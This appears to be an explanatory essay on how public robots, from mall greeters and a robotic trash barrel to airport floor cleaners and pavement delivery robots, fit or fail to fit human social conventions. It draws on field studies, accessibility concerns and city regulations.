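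This complicates the lesson of civil inattention. A robot that starts looking at seven metres and keeps its head turned until the person has passed will look for about three and a half seconds at ordinary walking pace, which is far too long by the standards of Garcia and colleagues' design. But participants took the same look from a guard as an offer of help. The head movement can therefore suit a robot that answers questions but not one that is delivering somebody's lunch.

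Nobody in this experiment had to speak to the robot, so the experiment measured how approachable the robot seemed. A staff member also chose which person the robot would pass. Hayashi says the method still needs to be tested with ordinary pedestrians. The plaza was nearly empty, with about one walker a minute during the guards' sessions, and the robot would have less freedom to choose its distance in a crowd.

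For *May I Help You?*, a study presented at the 2015 Human-Robot Interaction conference, Kato, Kanda and Ishiguro watched how staff in a shopping mall dealt with visitors. When a visitor started towards a member of staff, the staff member took a few steps to meet them. When it was unclear what the visitor wanted, staff only showed that they were available. A robot that did the same in a mall intruded less on pedestrians and still managed to start conversations.

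Such a robot has to infer from people's movements whether they want to talk. *Trajectories of people approaching the robot to interact*, a dataset from ATR, the Japanese laboratory where much of this work took place, shows why this is difficult. It labels walking paths according to whether the person meant to interact with the robot. Some people walked directly or roughly towards the robot from the start, and others changed course on the way. A third group was heading somewhere else and began talking only after the robot approached them, so they had no earlier intention to talk that software could have detected from their paths.

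The best argument for letting a robot make the first move is that a robot that waits for signs of interest will miss everybody who would have enjoyed a conversation but had not thought of it. The argument is stronger for a robot with something useful to offer than for one with a voucher, and it leaves open how many uninterested people the robot may disturb to find those who would enjoy talking.

### Visits to people at tables

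People who are sitting down can't change their route to avoid a robot. In *Experiences Developing Socially Acceptable Interactions for a Robotic Trash Barrel*, Yang, Mok and colleagues describe how a hidden operator steered an ordinary grey rubbish barrel on a robotic base around two dining areas at Stanford University. Over eight lunchtimes, the robot visited 155 parties, each a single person or a group that it addressed as a whole.

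In one session, the barrel stopped within arm's length of each table for thirty seconds without turning to face anybody, and 14 of 20 parties interacted with it. In another, it turned towards the people at the table and wiggled for five seconds. This time 21 of 22 parties interacted with it, and 18 of those said they had enjoyed it. The numbers are small and the sessions took place on different days, but the results agree with those from the mall, where people also responded better when they could see that the robot was addressing them. A barrel also has the advantage that its purpose is obvious to anyone with rubbish to throw away.

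Most complaints came from people who had no rubbish and so had nothing to gain from the visit. If the barrel stayed close, they called it "impolite" or "intrusive". One woman told it not to come any closer because it was entering her personal space. Some people with rubbish found that the barrel left too soon. A fixed stay of thirty seconds doesn't suit both groups, and to do better the robot would have to see what is on the table.

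Yang and colleagues found that people who wanted nothing to do with the barrel rarely said so. Most often they ignored it, however much it gestured or beeped. One woman held a hand beside her face, as if keeping back her hair, blocking her view of it. Another watched it until it came within arm's length and bumped into a chair at her table, then looked away at once. When it kept bumping and dragging the chair, she picked up a newspaper and appeared to read intently. She later confirmed that she had known it was trying to get her attention. Yang and colleagues call this "unteracting" because it took so much effort.

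Goffman would have recognised the withheld eye contact as an ordinary refusal. A person who wanted to talk would have understood and left, but the barrel, following its operator's instructions, carried on. Some refusals were harder to interpret, because people who had ignored the barrel turned round to film it as soon as it drove off, then hid their phones when it turned back. Yang and colleagues suspect that these people were shy, and think that a socially acceptable robot should be able to tell shyness from unwillingness. They may be right, but a robot can leave in both cases without doing harm, and shy people can still film it as it drives away.

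Groups engaged with the barrel at length once at least two members had noticed it. People on their own were less likely to engage, and so were groups in which only one member had noticed it and the rest were busy. This fits Goffman's idea of a "with", a party of people who are together. One member who answers an outsider turns away from the others, but two can share the interaction. To be welcome at a table, a robot should therefore check how many of the people there are looking at it before it comes closer.

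About ten years later, in autumn 2022, a related team took two such barrels to Astor Place, a busy plaza in Manhattan. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) analyses 274 interactions from ten hours in the field and 65 interviews with individuals or groups. The robots approached people's tables and offered their service, but many people did not know what they were supposed to do. One interviewee could not tell whether the robots could see or acknowledge them, or whether they "should just go and do something else".

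People read the barrel's movements as answers. A girl held up some rubbish and asked the barrel whether she could throw it in. After she did, it shook a little as it prepared to leave, and she asked "No?", as if it had turned her down. Others took a wobble caused by uneven ground for a yes. In Satake and colleagues' terms, these people were unsure, and they stayed unsure because the robot had no way to answer. Some people were also less interested in what the robot was offering than in who had sent it. Fourteen people raised privacy concerns about the cameras. Facing people and wiggling would not have helped with one man, who asked passers-by who was responsible and then pulled a barrel over.

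### What the success rate leaves out

Hayashi objected that robots which approach people also speak to those who have no use for them, and that researchers had given too little attention to the annoyance. The Robovie trials partly address this objection. The simple method had 37 failures and 20 successes, or nearly two failed approaches for each success, while the revised method had 26 failures and 33 successes. If a mall needed a fixed number of conversations a day, the revised robot would bother fewer people. But a mall that rents a robot for advertising is more likely to keep it approaching people until closing time, and then the number of people it bothers depends on how many it approaches per hour.

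The four kinds of failure also differ in how much they bother the pedestrian. People the robot can't reach don't mind, but people who refuse have to turn it away. Suppose that out of 100 people whom the simple robot approaches, 40 never notice it, 35 talk and 25 refuse. If everyone noticed the robot, and the newly aware people responded like the rest, about 58 would talk and 42 would refuse. The success rate would rise by 23 percentage points, but the share of people who had to turn the robot away would also rise, by 17 points. Avoiding people in a hurry should reduce refusals, but you can't tell from the success rate alone whether it reduces them enough to offset that rise.

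A person who talks with a robot may not have wanted a conversation. Okafuji, Ozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall*, put a robot 30 centimetres tall on a table in an Osaka mall and had it try three ways of getting people to stop. It raised a hand and asked people to talk with it, danced and sang, or acted as if it had a headache and muttered that it was in trouble and did not know what to do. Among more than 65,000 pedestrians, more stopped for the robot when it acted troubled than when it used the other two approaches, and they stayed longer. The troubled robot also outperformed four people recruited for the same job.

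Greeting people openly asks for their attention. A robot that seems distressed leaves them to start the conversation, which they do because decent people ask what is wrong. The mall robot's distress was feigned. Once someone had stayed in front of it for three seconds, it talked about one of the mall's shops, regardless of what the person had said, because it could not reliably recognise speech in the noise. The person then received a voucher for a bottle of water.

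More people stopped for this behaviour than for either of the other two, and the trick was harmless in an experiment marked as such. It would be a bad way to advertise routinely, because it relies on people's readiness to help and gives them a reason to ignore the next robot that really is stuck. At Stanford, passers-by did rescue the rubbish barrel each time it fell into a recess in the paving.

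Hayashi had tried a gentler way of attracting attention in an eight-day experiment at a railway station, where two robots talked to each other about the station and passengers could listen. About 18 percent of passers-by stopped, compared with 13 or 14 percent when there was only one robot. Listeners also found the information more interesting when the robots did not react to them. People who overhear a conversation have no duty to reply, so anyone uninterested could walk past without refusing anybody.

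## Moving among groups and queues: cleaning robots in an airport

A robot that mops floors has to get through places where people walk together, queue and wait, even though it has no reason to talk to them. Brown and colleagues followed two commercial cleaning robots around a large European airport to find out what such a machine would need to understand. The Nilfisk Liberty SC60 is chest-high, and the Ecobot 40 is hip-high.

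In one recording, the Ecobot was sweeping around a closed gate and disturbing nobody when a plane arrived and its passengers began to stream out. The robot drove into the crowd, got stuck behind a luggage trolley and stood in front of the gate while people walked around it. Eventually the cleaning supervisor had to drive it away. Its sensors and brakes seem to have worked as intended, but its task had changed when the floor it was cleaning became the passengers' route off the plane.

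### Why the study gives no error rates

Brown and colleagues recorded six hours of video in three public areas, using two handheld cameras and, for one session, a 360-degree camera on top of the larger robot. They picked out forty episodes of between ten seconds and three minutes in which something had gone wrong or which were odd, typical or unusually smooth. The team studied these together and transcribed 22 shorter clips moment by moment.

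They worked in such detail because a movement can change its meaning within a second. A count of sidesteps would not distinguish somebody who steps aside before a robot turns, to make room for it, from somebody who does so after the turn, to get out of its way.

The team used the robots as "breaching devices". A cleaning robot breaks social rules because nobody has built them into it, unlike Garfinkel's students, who broke rules on purpose. One clear case is enough to reveal a rule, however rarely it happens. If a queue parts and everyone in it stares at the robot, the queue had an order that the robot disturbed.

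The study gives no failure rates. The team chose the episodes for what they reveal, so the share of failures among them would reflect that choice more than the robots' performance. To estimate how often the robots cause trouble, someone would have to count every encounter, including the hundreds in which a passenger walked past.

The paper describes its clips as representative of what the team saw at the airport, but in its limitations it calls the examples "revealing edge cases". The second description is safer to rely on. Travellers may also have looked at the robots more than usual because two people with cameras and signs were walking beside them.

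### A stop that looks like an offer

In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child are walking through a hall, close to each other but not travelling together. A cleaning robot is crossing their path. If it kept going, it would probably be out of the way before they arrived, but it stops right in front of them. Both pairs stop too, and for a few seconds nobody moves. Then the pedestrians give up waiting and go around the robot, one pair on each side. Almost at once the robot starts again, moving into the new path of the mother and child and turning slightly towards them. The mother has to pull the child along nearly at a run to get past, while the couple look back and stare.

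People who walk towards each other adjust their paths continually, and each adjustment also shows where they mean to go. When the mother turned aside to avoid the robot, another pedestrian in its place would have seen where she was heading and held back or moved the other way. To do the same, a robot has to predict how people will respond to its own movements. Software that forecasts people's paths as if the robot were not there will be wrong whenever the robot is in their way.

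Brown and Broth had already described this trouble in self-driving cars, in a 2023 study with Erik Vinkhuyzen. They called it the halting problem, after an unrelated problem in computing. A vehicle stops without explanation, and nobody else can tell whether it is yielding or stuck. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos filmed by enthusiasts from the back seat. In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. As the car slows, the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family finally starts to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat then rolls down the window and calls out, "Sorry, self-driving car!", making the apology that Goffman would have expected from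 the car as the offender.

In both scenes the machine and the people set off at nearly the same time, probably because each side was waiting for a sign that the other would stay put and took a few seconds of stillness as that sign. Two people who meet in a doorway can get stuck in the same way, but one of them soon nods or waves the other through. The car did not respond to a wave, and the cleaning robot gave no signal.

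When a cleaning robot detects an obstacle, it currently waits in silence, according to *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*. Under the robot's rules, stopping is safe because a stationary machine can't run into anyone. But the people in front of it have to work out what the stop means. If they take it as an offer to let them go first, they step into the path the robot is about to take, which they would have avoided had it been moving. Hannah Pelikan, one of the airport researchers, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that human interaction has no "time-out mode", so showing uncertainty by stopping can itself create new problems.

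A misleading stop is still better than a collision, and a slow floor cleaner is much less dangerous than a car, so the case against stopping is strongest on the road. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, describes cars that halted because a traffic cone was slightly out of place, and notes that a car that stops in front of a fire engine is itself a hazard. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) also concludes that self-driving cars in cities need to interact with people rather than rely on passive fallbacks. The YouTube footage is now more than three years old and the software has changed, but Brown has since filmed robotaxis in the United States. He told Stockholm University that at four-way intersections they still wait a long time, sometimes start at the same moment as another car, and then stop again.

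A cleaning robot should keep its emergency brake but move in ways that make it need the brake less often. Brown lists five elements of movement that drivers can combine to make and accept offers: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. If the robot had slowed down early and pulled to one side, the two pairs in the hall would have seen which way to go. If it had then waited until they were past, the mother would not have had to race it.

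### Who belongs with whom

The four people in the hall formed two of Goffman's "withs". It would have been acceptable for the robot to pass between the couple and the mother, but not between the mother and her child. To choose the right gap, the robot would have had to see who was with whom.

Brown and colleagues draw on Ryave and Schenkein's *Notes on the art of walking* (1974) for the signs that people are walking together. Companions stay close, keep the same direction and pace, touch briefly, talk, glance at each other and turn their bodies towards one another. Being together is thus something people do through continual small adjustments as they walk, and others can see them doing it.

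A robot that judged by distance alone would have taken the four people in the hall for one group. Their direction of movement would not have helped much until the pairs separated, and by then the robot had already stopped. Talk, glances or a held hand would have been better evidence, but these are harder to detect than position, particularly for a robot at hip height in a crowd.

Groups that stand still are easier to define. *Detecting socially interacting groups using f-formation* (2021) specifies that the members of Kendon's F-formation have equal, direct and exclusive access to the space they share, and divides the arrangement into three zones:

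- The o-space is the empty area in the middle, which the members face.
- The p-space is the narrow ring in which they stand.
- The r-space lies outside the ring, where a passive listener or an outsider may stand.

*F-formation Detection* (2014) turns this into a method for finding groups in images. The method looks for a centre that lies within several people's areas of attention and assigns those people to one group. If somebody stands between a person and that centre, the method tends to exclude the blocked person, who no longer has direct access to the shared space. A robot that stops between one member of a conversation and the rest cuts that member off in a similar way, even if it touches nobody and everybody can see over it.

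### Steering into a queue

People in a queue form a group because they are waiting for the same thing, even though they may be strangers and do not stand around a shared space. In the airport, three people were queuing at a café when the larger robot turned and headed for the small gap between the man at the front and the woman behind him. He stepped forward, and the two women behind him stepped back. The robot stopped and wiggled left and right while all three stared at it. After a second or two, the second person moved again to widen the gap. The robot's steering wheel spun fully right and then fully left. Finally the robot turned away and went around the queue, and the third person had to get out of its way.

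The robot chose the busiest part of the floor, then did not use the gap that people had made for it, and they could not tell from its wheel movements what it would do next. Pelikan suggests in the Stockholm University interview that a vehicle should notice when people make room and quickly use the space. That is good advice in a corridor, but here the gap led through the queue to a counter surrounded by people, where the robot would have had nowhere to go. The three customers stepped back to make the best of a bad situation, so the gap they left was not necessarily a sensible route.

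People can see the order of a queue in how others are standing. Each person's place shows when their turn will come, and the line as a whole shows why they are standing there and where newcomers should join. Brown and colleagues cite John Lee and Rod Watson, who did research in the London Underground and a Paris market and found that people join a queue in a way that makes them recognisable as the last in it. Lee and Watson also noted that people in queues stand closer together than people in other moving groups. Someone who leaves a large gap, as a robot with a fixed personal-space rule would, may therefore not appear to be queuing.

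There is good evidence that a robot can learn to recognise this order. *Where Should I Join?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for machines that have to join a group, such as a powered wheelchair whose user tells it to join the queue at a coffee stall. The system first identifies which people in the camera image belong to the group the user named. A second network, trained on simulated formations, then chooses where the robot should stand and which way it should face. In a queue, the robot should stand between 0.5 and 1.2 metres from the last person and face within 30 degrees of the queue's direction.

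Fang and colleagues tested the system on 42 scenes with queues, conversations and audiences. It chose an acceptable position and direction 90 percent of the time and took about a second. They also tested vision-language models, AI models that take images or video together with text and answer in text. The best of these, GPT-5.5 with a few worked examples, reached 60 percent and took 49 seconds. It was slightly better than Fang's system at identifying the members of the group, but more often made mistakes when choosing a spot on the floor, which requires judging distances in three dimensions. Newer models may do better at this.

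Fang and colleagues' system succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on a four-legged robot. In five of the trials, another person joined the queue while the robot was on its way, and the robot still ended up in the right place in four of them.

Queues leave little room for error because the robot has to identify the last person correctly. The software builds its candidate groups from distances, so it could leave out someone like the customer in one test scene who was standing at twice the usual spacing. If that customer is the last in line, the robot cuts in front of them.

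The airport robot would also have had to recognise, without being told, that the three people formed a queue. It then had to treat the gaps between them as closed, but it did not need to join the line. That rule needs exceptions, since people do cross a long queue that stretches over a concourse, usually where there is a gap and with a word of apology. Whether a queue is open to crossing depends partly on what is on the other side.

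### What a patch of floor is for

Another clip shows the area outside a busy toilet, where eight people are waiting or going in. A cleaning robot moves back and forth about a metre from the doors. It cleans a small area that is empty for a few seconds, then keeps passing among the people, who have to move for it. A white-haired man is waiting for a companion, with their luggage at his feet. When she comes out, the robot approaches and starts to drive between the two of them and their bags. They grab the bags and step back. The robot stops in front of the toilet door, where it blocks people going in and out, and the woman stands watching it.

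The robot would have had to recognise that the bags belonged to the couple. Travellers keep their bags with them, as airports constantly tell them to, and *F-formation Detection* notes that the ring in which the members of a group stand also holds some of their belongings. A system that only avoids obstacles will pass a suitcase on either side. Software that groups only people will treat the space between the couple and their bags as a free route, although that is where they would least want a machine to go.

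The floor in front of the door was empty because people were using it to get in and out. A cleaning robot that looks for unoccupied floor will tend to go to such places, where it is most in the way. Fang and colleagues' system has a related weakness, because it treats the surroundings mainly as places where the robot can't stand rather than as clues to where it should stand.

Brown and colleagues borrow Lena Jayyusi's term "scenic intelligibility" for the human ability to see at a glance what is going on in a place. Someone who sees the toilet can tell why people are standing around with luggage, and can tell from where they stand which part of the floor serves as a waiting area. Brown and colleagues add that people understand each other partly from experience. Travellers know what it is like to guard a heavy suitcase while somebody is in the toilet, but a robot has never had to do it.

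That may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Someone who has never had children can learn from watching parents that a person with a pushchair needs the lift. A robot could learn similar connections from enough examples, and some don't need to be learned. Toilet doors stay where they are, so staff could mark the floor around them as off limits during busy hours. The airport could also send the robot the times when planes are due at each gate. Maps and timetables are less help with a queue that forms in an unusual place, or with people who gather because a flight is late.

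### Three ideas for designers

Brown and colleagues propose three "strong concepts" for robot movement. In design research, a strong concept is an idea more general than a single example but more concrete than a theory.

Sequentiality of movement means that each movement responds to the one before it and affects the one that follows. Their example is a robot at a lift, which should position itself so that others can see it is waiting, not just stop nearby. The robot that raced the mother and child failed in this respect because it responded to the mother's detour by moving into her new path.

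Membership categorisation means recognising who people are to one another and what they are doing, whether they are a family, a queue or staff at work. A robot could plan its route better if it could tell a person in a queue from somebody standing outside a door with a lot of luggage. Brown and colleagues also want robots to distinguish kinds of people, since this affects who should give way to whom. This needs more caution than recognising that two people are together, which doesn't require guessing their roles from their appearance. Recognising a cleaner by a uniform or a blind pedestrian by a white cane is useful, but a model that infers people's roles from their general appearance could copy the unequal treatment that Goffman's successors found in streets.

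The third concept, scenic intelligibility, calls for designers to take account of what people do in a place and when. An area that is deserted at one time of day may be crowded at another, and a robot that could tell the difference would also clean more efficiently.

Engineers can use the concepts to decide what to ask about a planned movement, but not to calculate the answers. Brown and colleagues leave the engineering to later work and have not tested whether a robot designed around the concepts would cause less trouble.

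### Whether the robots are good enough

There is a strong case that these robots are already good enough. They mostly avoided collisions and caused only momentary delays, and people walked around them and carried on. The cleaning staff found that the robots saved time, and the robots also helped present the airport as modern.

Brown and colleagues accept all this but don't think it settles the question. Public places can absorb a great deal of disruption because the people in them keep repairing it. When a couple pull their bags out of a robot's path, the floor gets cleaned and nothing appears to have gone wrong. Researchers call what bystanders do to let a robot through "accommodation work". It takes little effort from each person, but the small frustrations add up. Cleaners also have to position the robots, watch them and rescue them, and the team observed a call to a manufacturer about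 one that was not working properly. The robots changed the cleaners' work as well as reducing it. If robots become common, conduct that is now a minor nuisance could start to block the places where they work.

The argument about accumulated frustration is plausible, but it depends on rates that the study does not provide. If a robot delays 200 people an hour by three seconds each, passengers lose ten minutes in total, which may be acceptable for most of an hour's mopping. It would be harder to justify if the delays were longer or if staff spent half the hour supervising. The total also doesn't show how unevenly the delays fall, since a lone traveller with a small backpack can step around a robot more easily than someone with a child and three suitcases.

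Brown and colleagues are more convincing when they object to collision avoidance as the standard. The tests behind it measure very little about social conduct. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) spent three years evaluating public robots, including one that cleaned a pedestrian underpass. Their paper, *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, describes the cylinders and cones that engineers use to check whether a safety sensor can detect a person. Some have a black covering that reflects as little light as corduroy trousers. Passing such a test shows that a robot can detect a dark trouser leg, but not whether it would recognise that the leg belongs to someone in a queue.

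Memmesheimer and colleagues add that most available standards come from industry and are written for healthy working adults who have been instructed about the risks. The standards also consider harm to one individual rather than to a group. They do not fit the case of a child in an airport, whose mother has not been told what the robot will do after it stops.

The airport's cleaners prefer to run the robots at night, when the gates are quieter and there are fewer queues to drive into. This is simpler than teaching the robots to recognise groups and queues. Delivery robots can't work only at night, because they have to be on the pavement when customers want lunch.

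## Sharing the pavement: delivery robots on city streets

Starship Technologies runs knee-high, six-wheeled robots that carry coffee and groceries along the pavements of several British towns. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2023) describes what happens around them. The team shot about twelve hours of video in Milton Keynes and Northampton on three days between August 2022 and March 2023. They either ordered a delivery and walked with the robot from the shop to the drop-off point, or followed whichever robot they came across. Pelikan, who also worked on the airport study, spent a week in Tallinn checking the British observations against what she saw there.

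Most people the team observed paid the delivery robots hardly any attention. They moved a little to let a robot pass and carried on with what they were doing. The team also saw some people help or attack the robots, the behaviours on which earlier research had concentrated. One passer-by interrupted a walk to press the crossing button for a waiting robot, and another grabbed a robot's antenna and pulled it.

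### Making way

In one clip, a window cleaner sees a robot coming, stops work and clears a space on the pavement. A pedestrian would have hurried through, as people do when somebody is waiting for them. The robot seems to slow down, perhaps because the passage is narrow. "Come on, then," says the cleaner, possibly to share the moment with the researcher who is filming, and then "hurry up", with a little kick. The cleaner had done the robot a favour and was tired of waiting for it to pass, but anyone who saw only the kick might record it as an attack.

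On the same street, a worker delivering food to a restaurant is putting traffic cones around an open basement door. As a robot approaches, the worker pulls a trolley out of its way and waits to place the next cone. The robot stops, turns right, swings briefly left and turns right again, while the worker pulls the trolley in twice more and then watches to see that the robot clears it. The episode lasts ten seconds. Passing pedestrians also change course to stay out of the robot's likely path.

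Pedestrians also accommodate robots in smaller ways. When a robot comes towards them, two people walking side by side fall into single file, move to the kerb and squeeze past a lamppost. Another pedestrian, caught between a robot and a lamppost, twists sideways and lifts a bag.

Sometimes people can't anticipate what a delivery robot will do. In one case, a pedestrian is walking behind a robot and matching its speed when it drives over some markings on the ground and brakes so sharply that its back wheels leave the pavement. The pedestrian nearly trips, throws out an arm for balance, and tries to overtake on the left, then walks away to the right when the robot stops again at a crossing. No visible obstacle was blocking the way. This is the same halting problem seen at the airport and with self-driving cars, except that here the person at risk is behind the machine. Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves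 add in *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design* that uneven surfaces, including some that cities install for accessibility, can cause robots to slow down or brake hard.

A robot would need different abilities to follow the rules in each of these scenes. To use the window cleaner's gap properly, it would have to recognise that someone had stopped working to let it through, which is hard. Checking for people close behind before braking for an uncertain sensor reading is much easier, and so is knowing when rubbish is collected. Any resident could have named the collection day, but bins on the pavement repeatedly held up one robot, for between 30 seconds and more than a minute at a time.

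### Accommodation work

These efforts are accommodation work, like that of the airport travellers who pulled their bags aside. Pelikan and colleagues argue that people on the street effectively grant the robots passage. A delivery that the robot's maker may describe as autonomous also depends on a window cleaner, a restaurant worker and everybody who stepped towards the kerb, none of whom ordered anything. For people who work on the street, letting the robot through also interrupts their paid work.

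Like the airport study, this one shows what forms the work takes but not how much of it a typical delivery requires. The team also did not study the staff who monitor the fleet remotely, so a human operator may have caused some of the robots' hesitation.

The paper's most useful distinction is between accommodation and acceptance. People walk round a badly parked car because it is quicker than arguing, even if they disapprove of where the driver left it, and with a robot there is nobody present to argue with. A company that looked only at its robots' records would see the trolley scene as a short delay followed by a successful pass, and might conclude that the restaurant worker was content to share the pavement.

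Pelikan and colleagues also say that accommodation implies reciprocity. Two pedestrians who meet in a narrow place each give up some room, or one waits and the other hurries and nods. The window cleaner's "hurry up" makes sense as a demand for that reciprocity, which a robot can't provide if it can't hurry, nod or move over.

### Larger fleets

These streets had few robots at a time, and fleets have since grown quickly. Serve Robotics, an American company, had robots in two Los Angeles neighbourhoods in 2023 and now has 500 robots across 40, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*. In December 2026 it expanded into a part of Chicago's South Side with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*.

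On 31 August 2026, a woman out for a run in Chicago filmed a cluster of robots blocking the pavement. They belonged to Coco Robotics, Serve's main competitor in the city. In a statement printed in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco blamed a "deployment error" that made several robots change route at once as they left their station for the day. The company apologised to residents and said it had cleared the robots within minutes, corrected the routing and added safeguards.

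The explanation is plausible, and it suggests a problem that the British videos could not show. Pedestrians make their mistakes separately, so someone nearby can usually compensate, but robots with the same software and instructions can all make the same mistake at once. A person who would happily step around one robot has nowhere to step when several are in the way.

Most complaints concern single robots. Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident, liked the machines until he met one while walking with his family. In CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, he recalls its bright headlights and says "we instinctively got out of its way". The video team would have recorded that as a successful accommodation, but he later started a petition. By 8 December 2025 it had more than 2,350 signatures and over 350 incident reports, according to the petition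 website's count in Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The reports most often described obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing. Nobody seems to have verified them, and people who visit such a website are more likely than others to have had a bad experience.

A few incidents were more serious. Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he turned a corner near his home, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag. He needed stitches. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a Chicago Tribune article from March 2026, describes a fall over a Serve robot that may be the same one. The injured man said he got stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he had "simply walked away" without visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him. A Serve robot and, two days later, a Coco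 robot also drove into bus shelters and shattered the glass.

People have also knocked delivery robots over. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) reports the second such incident in the city centre in two weeks. This may have been late-night fun more than protest, but it casts doubt on the idea that people accept the robots just because they let them pass.

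### Pedestrians who cannot step aside

Accommodating a delivery robot requires people to see it, predict its path and move out of the way quickly. Many disabled people can't do all three, so they can't make the adjustments that make the robot seem harmless to everyone else.

Haben Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, retells an encounter with a Starship robot that Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, wrote about in 2019. The robot was blocking a kerb ramp, and Ackerman, afraid to stay in the street any longer, climbed the kerb outside the ramp, which jolts her painfully and can leave her stuck halfway up. Six months after that article appeared, Girma met a robot and waited for it to back up, but it did not move. Girma could walk, so she had options that Ackerman lacked. She also recalls that disabled activists fought for kerb ramps. Robots now depend on those ramps, and one that stops at the foot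 or top of a ramp blocks a wheelchair user's only safe route.

In September 2025, a Serve robot collided with a man named Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, in the Los Angeles area. He said in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) that the way it moved "just seemed really intentional". The robot almost certainly had no such intention, but people look for a motive when they can't make sense of a movement, as the families of Garfinkel's students did. After Chaney spoke out, strangers online accused him of staging the collision for a lawsuit, disparaged his disability and sent death threats. Seeing this may have discouraged others from reporting what happened to them.

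Blind pedestrians may hear little warning of an electric delivery robot. If it stops, as its safety rules require, it can become harder to locate. They will find it with a white cane, but perhaps only a step before they would walk into it.

Filming on the street is likely to understate these effects because it misses wheelchair users who have switched to another route or now ask someone else to fetch their shopping.

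### What cities require

Most American rules treat a robot as a kind of pedestrian with fewer privileges. Florida's statute, *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (Florida Senate, 2025), gives robots the rights and duties of pedestrians on pavements and crossings, but requires them to yield to people and not to "unreasonably interfere" with them. Washington, DC's transport department (DDOT) sets similar terms in its permits. Robots must always yield to pedestrians, stay below 10 miles per hour and weigh no more than 90 pounds (41 kilograms) without cargo, and the company must have a process for removing one that breaks down.

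In road traffic, a driver yields at a junction by stopping short of the place where the paths cross, which leaves it free. When a delivery robot meets a person head-on on a pavement, it can stop and still be in the person's way. If a robot 60 centimetres wide stops in the middle of a two-metre pavement, it leaves 70 centimetres on either side, about the full width of many wheelchairs. Stopping at one edge would leave 1.4 metres.

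The Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables* reports that in June 2026 Rhonda Anderson, vice mayor of the city near Miami, complained that Serve's robots straddle the centre of the pavement even where it is wide. Yariel Diaz of Serve answered that the middle is safest because it is away from car doors and people stepping in from the street. Diaz said that a robot that can't move aside quickly will stop until a remote supervisor decides what to do. Anderson replied that a stopped robot is a barrier if it forces a wheelchair user to back up. One commissioner, however, said that robots had stopped to let him and others cross first.

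The commission voted unanimously that robots must always yield, travel at no more than 7 miles per hour and not stand on public pavements for over 30 minutes unless they are collecting or delivering food. State law prevents the city from banning them or limiting their number. The 30-minute limit deals with parked robots, but a robot that blocks somebody's way for thirty seconds still complies. Florida's ban on unreasonable interference comes closer to the tacit rule, though somebody still has to decide what is unreasonable. A rule that robots must keep to one side and leave a stated width free whenever they stop would be easier to check. Robots that can follow a pavement can also follow its edge, so they would not need any new perception of social life to obey it. Serve's objection about car doors is valid, but it means the company is choosing whose risk to reduce.

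Chicago is among the cities still experimenting. When it announced its pilot, its transport commissioner wanted to learn whether robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users" (City of Chicago, 2022), which is a stricter test than avoiding injuries. The companies must report injuries, and the city told Axios that it was also monitoring how robots use pavements alongside pedestrians. The petitioners complain that it hasn't published its findings. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts. The radio station WBEZ reported that 83.7 percent of survey respondents in one ward strongly disagreed with an expansion, and that the alderman refused it.

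In July 2026, Glendale, California, considered a moratorium on delivery robots but chose a citywide pilot by three votes to two (Butcher, *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*). Toronto's council went furthest, banning the robots from pavements and cycle lanes until the province has a pilot scheme, after the city's accessibility committee had asked for restrictions (Carey, 2021, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*).

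The legal position of delivery robots in Britain is unsettled. Living Streets, a campaign group, called in October 2026 for a complete ban, and says that robots operate in seven towns and cities without any laws to govern them. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) also reports the government's reply that existing services run in partnership with local authorities, which can be true even if no such laws exist. Ministers plan to use a new bill to allow trials with "a clear, lawful route to market", which suggests that the present route is unclear. They have promised to study the effect on vulnerable pedestrians and to consult the public before making permanent rules.

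### The operators' case

The best argument for the robots is that they replace cars. A Coco representative told the council in Culver City, near Los Angeles, that it makes no sense to use a two-ton car to carry a one-pound burrito less than a mile, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026). Cars kill pedestrians, so a robot that annoys many people could still make a neighbourhood safer to walk in. How much safer depends on what the robots replace. Serve told Glendale that its 20,000 deliveries there meant 20,000 fewer car trips, which assumes that no customer would otherwise have walked, had the food delivered by bicycle or cooked at home.

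The companies' own safety figures are also good. Coco said its robot's collision with the bus shelter was the first of its kind in more than one million miles of deliveries. According to Government Technology, Coco and Serve together reported only a handful of safety incidents over nearly 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025. The petition's 350 reports would come to about one for every 85 of those miles. The two counts are compatible because the companies were counting safety incidents, while the petition mostly collected obstructions. Neither gives a reliable rate of obstruction. Some petitioners may have reported the same robot, and most people who step round one will never report it.

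Operators have also done some work for disabled pedestrians. Serve Robotics says it developed sounds with the blind community to help people locate its robots, and that each robot has raised lettering and braille. According to Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026), the company contacts disability organisations when it launches in a new place, and their questions about canes, guide dogs and narrow paths have improved its robots. Braille is useful only once someone has found the robot. The sounds address a real need, but they help only if people can hear them over traffic and recognise what they mean.

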